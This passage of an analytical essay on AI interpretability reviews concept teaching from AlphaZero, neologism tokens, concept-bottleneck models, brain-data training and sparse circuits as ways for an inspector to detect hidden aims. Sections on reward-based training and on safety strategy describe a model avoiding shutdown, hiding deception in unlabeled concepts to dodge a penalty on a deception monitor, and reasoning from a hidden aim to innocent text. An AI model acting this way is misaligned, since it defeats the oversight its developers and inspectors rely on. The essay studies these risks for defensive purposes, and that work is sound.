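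A second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then measured how closely each set of directions could reconstruct the concept's vector. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the human games give only the direction (1, 0), the closest reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's games give the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is exact, so the novelty score is 16 − 0 = 16. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving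 fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something new. At one late layer, the activations from its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 from human games. The board positions themselves spanned almost the same number in both sets (728 and 730). But the two sets could still combine the same elements differently, so some of the extra directions may reflect unusual positions rather than new concepts.

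Four grandmasters then took part. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

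| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but because scores change by whole puzzles, this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement.

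The grandmasters' gain is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's lines may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They compared the student network with a control trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. A group that studied equally surprising but unrelated lines would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

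In a puzzle for one concept taught to the players, the natural move brings a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero instead uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreats it to that square. The pawn move weakens the Black king's position, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. On another concept, about valuing space over captured pieces, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because that move let Black keep an extra pawn.

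The grandmasters became somewhat better at finding AlphaZero's moves, though they still missed more than half of the later puzzles. Nobody has a satisfactory description of what they learned. Schut and colleagues offer partial descriptions, which they say may not capture the concepts fully. The players' skill does not let them tell anyone else why a move is good, which an inspector would often need to know. The experiment also can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers tested only a small selection of concepts that they had already found to be teachable to a network.

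### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues did not need to name each concept because grandmasters are good at learning from examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that in general people and machines will need new words. Words are short enough to reuse and can be combined. A made-up name would also remind readers that a unit's meaning is still unknown, whereas calling it a "sentiment neuron" invites them to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

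To create such a word, they add an entry to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts the vector until the word makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The rest of the model doesn't change, so prompts without the word produce the same outputs as before.

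Training a new word can convey a human concept to a model or a model's concept to people. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a word for "good" using the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When they used this word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. Asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which is consistent with the low scores it often gave refusals. The researchers could thus learn something about Gemma's standard by using the word, although the difference in scores was small.

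Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked whether a model can say what a new word means. They trained new words for seven simple kinds of answer on a small version of Gemma and asked it to describe each word. They tested each description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each prompt closed, so 100% means the answers matched the examples on average.

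| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked, although Gemma had never seen a description of the words during training. But when the concept was answers that use "like" often, the description missed most of what the word did. So a model can act on a concept it cannot fully put into words.

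A description can also produce the intended behaviour in a model while misleading a person. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Their test confirms that a description causes the right behaviour, but a person told that the word meant "lack" would not expect short answers. To find out whether a description helps people, researchers would have to ask them to predict the model's answers from it.

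All seven concepts were also ones that people already had, so the researchers could recognise a good description. For a concept that people lack, they could judge a description only by the model's behaviour. *Concept Tokens* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It trains a new token for a frozen model using only written definitions of a concept, and tests whether the token can, for example, steer the model away from made-up answers. Since somebody has to write the definitions first, this helps people communicate their own concepts to a model but not learn the model's.

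### How far the replies go

The chess experiment shows that experts can learn at least some concepts that a machine found first, so human concepts are not a fixed limit. But the four players in the experiment, all among the world's strongest, studied only three or four concepts each. A system that is superhuman in many fields might have far more concepts than people could study before a newer version replaced it. Chess also has clear rules and programs strong enough to judge a move, so students can check what they learn. In a field where nobody can check the answers, people could learn a mistaken or deceptive concept as readily as a good one.

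New concepts may also be built from old ones. Schut and colleagues found links between AlphaZero's concepts and familiar ones such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, and they describe many of its ideas as unusual combinations of known principles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words if the description is long enough, but they doubt that people could work with such descriptions. They compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house".

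Describing a model's concepts in terms of familiar ones could take a very long description. Ten yes-or-no concepts can occur in 1,024 combinations. A rule gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and most of them take about 1,000 bits to state. With 30 concepts, most rules take about a billion bits. Trained networks don't learn rules at random, and useful concepts probably have much shorter definitions. Still, a person may not be able to grasp a concept even if it is built from familiar parts. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks people could translate a network into readable code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to millions of lines.

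A third possibility is to leave some concepts uninterpreted but track when the model uses them. Havasi and colleagues' bottleneck does this with its hidden units, and Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, has separate channels for concepts with and without human labels. A user can then see how much of an answer came from the uninterpreted concepts, provided that the named concepts don't carry information beyond their labels.

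However, the size of the unlabelled channels' contribution can be misleading, because even a small contribution can change the answer. Suppose the named concepts give option A a score of 5.0 and option B a score of 4.9, and the unlabelled channels add 0.2 to B. The unlabelled channels supply only about 2% of the total score, but they change the answer from A to B. A better warning would show whether removing them changes the answer.

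Such a warning is most useful when it is rare, because a person can then review the few answers that depend on unread concepts. If people use a system because it detects things they miss, the warning will appear on many of its most valuable answers. It would also appear on answers that come from a hidden error or a bad aim, and it would not distinguish the two kinds.

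## Human-like representations as a safety strategy

Suppose a company wants a model to run part of its business, and an inspector has to decide whether the model has an aim its developers did not intend, such as avoiding shutdown. The model's good behaviour so far is not enough to tell, so she wants to read its aims from its internals.

Human-like representations would work as a safety strategy only if four conditions were met. The part of the network that people can read has to cover the computations that determine what the model does. It has to represent goals and plans as well as objects. Its labels have to stay accurate when developers train the model further by rewarding results. The approach also has to be cheap enough for developers to adopt.

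### How much of the computation people could read

Similarity training shapes the distances between finished representations. After AligNet training, an inspector can expect a picture's neighbours to make sense to her, but the training doesn't constrain how the layers computed the picture's position or how a larger system uses it. An importance map shows which parts of the input influenced the network, but not what the network computed from them. Brain recordings constrain only a few layers, and only for the pictures or stories used in the recordings. Named concepts come closest to meeting the requirement, because in a strict bottleneck the answer has to be computed from them.

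*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to build a bottleneck into a language model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. To get labels, the company extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A concept module sits between the main network and the final layer, which scores every possible next token. The module splits the main network's output into known concepts with human labels, unknown concepts learned without labels, and a residual containing the rest. Each token's score is the exact sum of the three contributions.

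To keep the sum readable, Madsen and colleagues let at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at a time. Later in training, they also switched off the residual at random 30% of the time so that the model would rely on it less. The share of each prediction that came through concepts rose from 0.85 to 0.88. That share includes unknown concepts, so the part an inspector could read by name is smaller.

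The concept module also holds only 4% of the model's parameters. The other 96% determine which concepts activate, through steps that are not labeled. If the model reasoned from a hidden aim to an innocent sentence, the module would show which concepts produced the words, but the reasoning that selected the sentence would have taken place in the unlabeled part.

### Do the concepts include goals?

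Most of the evidence in favour of human-like representations comes from image recognition, where the concepts are visible objects such as sparrows and teapots rather than aims, which cannot be photographed. Steerling-8B's labels cover a far wider range of concepts, but they record what a passage is about. An honest essay on fraud would be labelled "fraud", while a fraudulent invoice might be labelled only "invoices". Even a perfectly accurate unit for deception would therefore show that the model is writing about deception, not whether it is deceiving the person inspecting it.

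In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the best argument that shared concepts matter for an AI system's aims. They hold that people cannot give a system their values until it shares the concepts in which they express those values. A young child, for example, thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what is fair, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

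A system that uses the right words may still not mean what people mean by them. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. Everything the linguist observes fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". Similarly, a classifier that says "wolf" whenever it sees snow will seem to know the word until someone shows it a wolf on grass. Rane and colleagues' standard for success is that people can communicate with an AI system as reliably as they do with one another. They think this will take experience through several senses and repeated interaction, as well as text.

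The argument is weakest in its claim that shared concepts must come first. A doctor can look after a patient who believes in the four humours without believing in them herself, as long as she can predict what the patient will understand and accept. A capable system might likewise model our concepts alongside quite different ones of its own. The argument is also about telling a system what we want, whereas an inspector is trying to find out what the system wants. A system could understand fairness, as a con artist does, without aiming to be fair.

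### An experiment on learning human values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations make values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people judged how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and difficulty, with 20 people rating each quality.

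A simple learning program then had to find highly rated actions by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating, plus a little noise. It learned on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Its measure of how similar the actions were came from one of 20 language models and stayed fixed throughout. This let the researchers test whether programs with more human-like similarity measures did better.

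The program predicts the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. In the simplest case it has tried two actions, with ratings *y*₁ and *y*₂, and predicts

*ŷ* = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *r*)

where *c* is the new action's similarity to each of the two and *r* is their similarity to each other. Suppose ratings run from −3 to 3, and the program has received −3 and −2 for two kinds of theft with *r* = 0.6. If it recognises a third kind of theft as similar, with *c* = 0.8, it predicts −2.5 and avoids it. If its similarities are less human-like and *c* is 0.1, it predicts −0.3 and may well try it.

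On the unseen actions, programs with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings for nine of the ten qualities, with correlations from about 0.2 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, at −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect that there is no shared standard of difficulty to learn because people differ too much in what they find hard.

The results are more mixed for safety during learning, the main promised benefit, where correlations with the average rating were lower, between 0.08 and 0.36. For four qualities, including morality, the more human-like programs chose more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices fell just below the cutoff, while severe ones became rarer. In their simulations with deliberately corrupted similarities, the program did worse than one that learned about each action separately when agreement fell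 below a certain level, so a slightly human-like representation can be worse than none.

A control experiment replaced the ratings with the number of characters in each description. During learning, a program that judged similarity by length then scored higher than one that used human similarities, averaging 80 against 70. On morality, the length-based program averaged 44, while the one that used human similarities averaged 80. Human-like similarities evidently help with learning human judgments in particular.

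It is doubtful how far this carries over to current systems. The sample included only 20 language models. A correlation of 0.13 across 20 models would not be significant, so the very small *p*-values seem to come from counting repeated runs of the same model as independent evidence. When nine chatbots played the game through text, the correlation with the average rating dropped to 0.1, partly because chatbots hardly ever chose a bad action. The raters were also all English-speaking internet users in the United States.

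A more basic limit for the inspector is that the program learns to do whatever the ratings reward. Human-like similarities would presumably also help it learn a swindler's preferences faster.

### The neuroscience programme

Brain recordings are the only training signal that has been proposed as a way to capture intent directly. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, from simulating whole brains to copying the order in which evolution produced abilities. One is to fine-tune models on brain data. They argue that a model can imitate what people do by a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations, whereas brain activity reflects the process behind the behaviour. They expect brain data to be most valuable where people find it hard to label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgment, or where the hidden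 state itself is of interest, as with malice, duplicity and sycophancy.

They acknowledged that nobody had yet clearly demonstrated this in a way directly relevant to safety. They cite one study that fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect, possibly because it had too little data. More recently, *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a speech model that generalised better and needed less data after training on fMRI. These performance gains are not evidence about the model's aims.

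Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by the safety problem each would address. They put fine-tuning on brain data under robustness and under specification, which means getting a system to do what its users intend. They assign assurance, which means verifying that a system works as intended, to other proposals, such as analysing networks with the methods of neuroscience. So even the programme's advocates don't present human-like representations mainly as something to inspect.

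They also address the objection that people are a poor model of safety, given that we fight wars, favour our own groups and fall for manipulation. They propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That seems right as a goal, but it is hard to do with the training methods described earlier. Training a network to match the similarity structure of a brain area copies whatever is in the recordings, and no one knows which part of an fMRI pattern reflects cooperation and which part reflects prejudice.

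### What happens when training rewards results

Developers of language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic tests score highly. Nothing in this reward keeps a unit's meaning fixed, and almost none of the experiments on human signals continued into this stage. The gaze experiment on a vision-language model did, and the small accuracy gain from gaze data disappeared after reinforcement learning, but the improvement in the model's pointing remained.

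Even without training on rewards, one of Steerling-8B's interpretability losses became unstable. This loss keeps the known concepts statistically independent of the unknown ones, so that labelled information doesn't leak into the unlabelled channel. The instability appeared late in pretraining, as the model came to depend on its own predicted concepts instead of the true labels. Madsen and colleagues replaced the loss with a version that also covers the residual, and brought the loss down by 19%. They then fine-tuned the model on example conversations with the interpretability losses still on, and report that it remained interpretable.

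This is encouraging, but a model that imitates example answers has little reason to reorganise its concepts. In reward-based training, a model tries many answers of its own, and those that score well become more likely, including answers that depend on crucial information carried by the unknown concepts. Developers could keep the concept loss on to resist this, but they would then need accurate labels for both the topic and the purpose of text the model has just written.

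Using the labels in training makes the problem worse. Suppose a deceptive answer earns one extra point of reward, and the developer subtracts two points whenever the unit for deception is active. The model can avoid the penalty by not deceiving, but it earns one point more if it keeps deceiving and carries the information in unknown concepts. Concept leakage, which also occurs under ordinary training, already gives it a way to do this. The unit is inactive in both cases. An inspector could trust the unit more if nobody had used it in training, but developers would then have to give up one of the most tempting uses of a readable model.

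### What each signal costs, and who pays

The costs below come from different models and tasks, so they show rough sizes and can't rank the signals precisely.

| Human signal | Capability cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgments | Average performance rose, though gLocal lost 0.5 to 1 point on some fine distinctions | Developers, for modest extra compute, and users who need those distinctions |
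| Importance maps | Results ranged from a gain of about 4 points for a harmonized vision transformer to a loss of nearly 12 for a ResNet-50 trained on SALICON | Developers, and in medicine the experts who outline the images |
| Brain recordings | Training took 2 to 5.5 times as long in two studies, with small changes in accuracy on clean pictures where researchers reported them | Laboratories, volunteers in scanners and animals with implants |
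| Named concepts | Bottlenecks lost 2 to 7 points on birds and about 4 on ImageNet, and Steerling-8B scored about 10% below its peers | Developers, for annotation, and every user of a weaker model |

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. It beat the two weakest of them, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the strongest, OLMo 2, by almost 16 points. All six used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap combines the effect of interpretability with the effect of a smaller compute budget. Madsen and colleagues also trained matched models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and report a small drop in performance that did not grow with scale. These are the developer's own measurements, and the range stops far short of the largest models.

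The main expense of training on brain recordings is collecting them. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds, because the signal is noisy. The best fMRI decoder in their survey extracted about 7 bits a second. At that rate, 100 hours in a scanner yields about 300 kilobytes, less than a fifth of what speech conveys in the same time. They conclude that brain data must either reveal something that behaviour can't or become cheaper per bit.

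Of the four, only similarity training has fairly consistently improved performance, and the improvement was smaller on the stronger SigLIP2. With the other three, the developer alone bears the drawbacks of human-aligned training, while people outside the company get much of the benefit of a readable model. Even a small loss in performance may therefore deter a company in close competition, unless customers or regulators ask for models they can inspect.

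### Interpreting an ordinary model afterwards

The main alternative is to train the best model possible and study it later with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. This doesn't reduce capability, and it works on existing models. Madsen and colleagues object that such tools are used to explain a model that was never trained to be explained. A probe, for instance, can show that information can be decoded from a model, but not whether the model uses it.

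*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a medical task. Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, read 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards and Qwen 45%. The researchers then tried to correct the misses by changing the models' internals.

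| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts linked to hazards | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random named concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Changing sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a direction that separates detected from missed hazards | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

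Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones, but the model may have been too erratic at triage for any correction to show up. Steerling-8B flagged about 36% of the hazards in this set of cases. If it had flagged them at random, asking again would have "corrected" 36% of the misses and "lost" 64% of the detections. Changing random concepts gave similar figures, 31% and 62%. The test of the sparse autoencoder was also weak, since Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens and about 1,450 of its features were active at a time, which is far from sparse.

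A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance, although Qwen itself missed more than half the hazards. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain much more knowledge than its answers express. But part of the probe's score may come from differences in who wrote the cases. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two kinds of text would score about 0.83.

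An inspector checking a model for bad aims needs to read it more than steer it, so the probe result is more relevant to her. It suggests that an ordinary model may hold readable information without human-aligned training. But she would need examples of models known to have hidden aims to train a probe for them.

### Training for sparse circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable, without any human data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary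 models with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the type forward to the end of the string. Freezing everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, while disabling the circuits greatly reduced it.

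Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. It did, and the same method caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The inspector would like to predict failures nobody has seen yet, but the studies of similarity judgments, importance maps and brain recordings did not test whether people could do this.

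The sparse models developed units for things people can name, such as the depth of a list, although nobody had trained them to match people. As with the sparse word vectors of 2012, constraining the form of the representation made it readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can also be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

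Sparse training falls far short of the cost requirement. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say that training frontier models this way is infeasible. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they concede that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

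They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. To make this more practical, they suggest using it to understand only a narrow set of situations that matter, such as deception or goal-seeking. So far they have tried bridges on two small coding tasks. In one, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other type.

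Of the three routes, this is the only one that explicitly targets goal-seeking and also traces the computation step by step, but it is the least developed at scale. Human-aligned training could still be useful alongside the others. If it made the features of a sparse autoencoder easier to name, an inspector could examine more of them in the same time, and similarity training takes so little compute that even a small gain would be worthwhile. One test would be to plant the same hidden aim in several copies of a model, give some of them human-aligned training, and see whether inspectors find the aim sooner in those copies.
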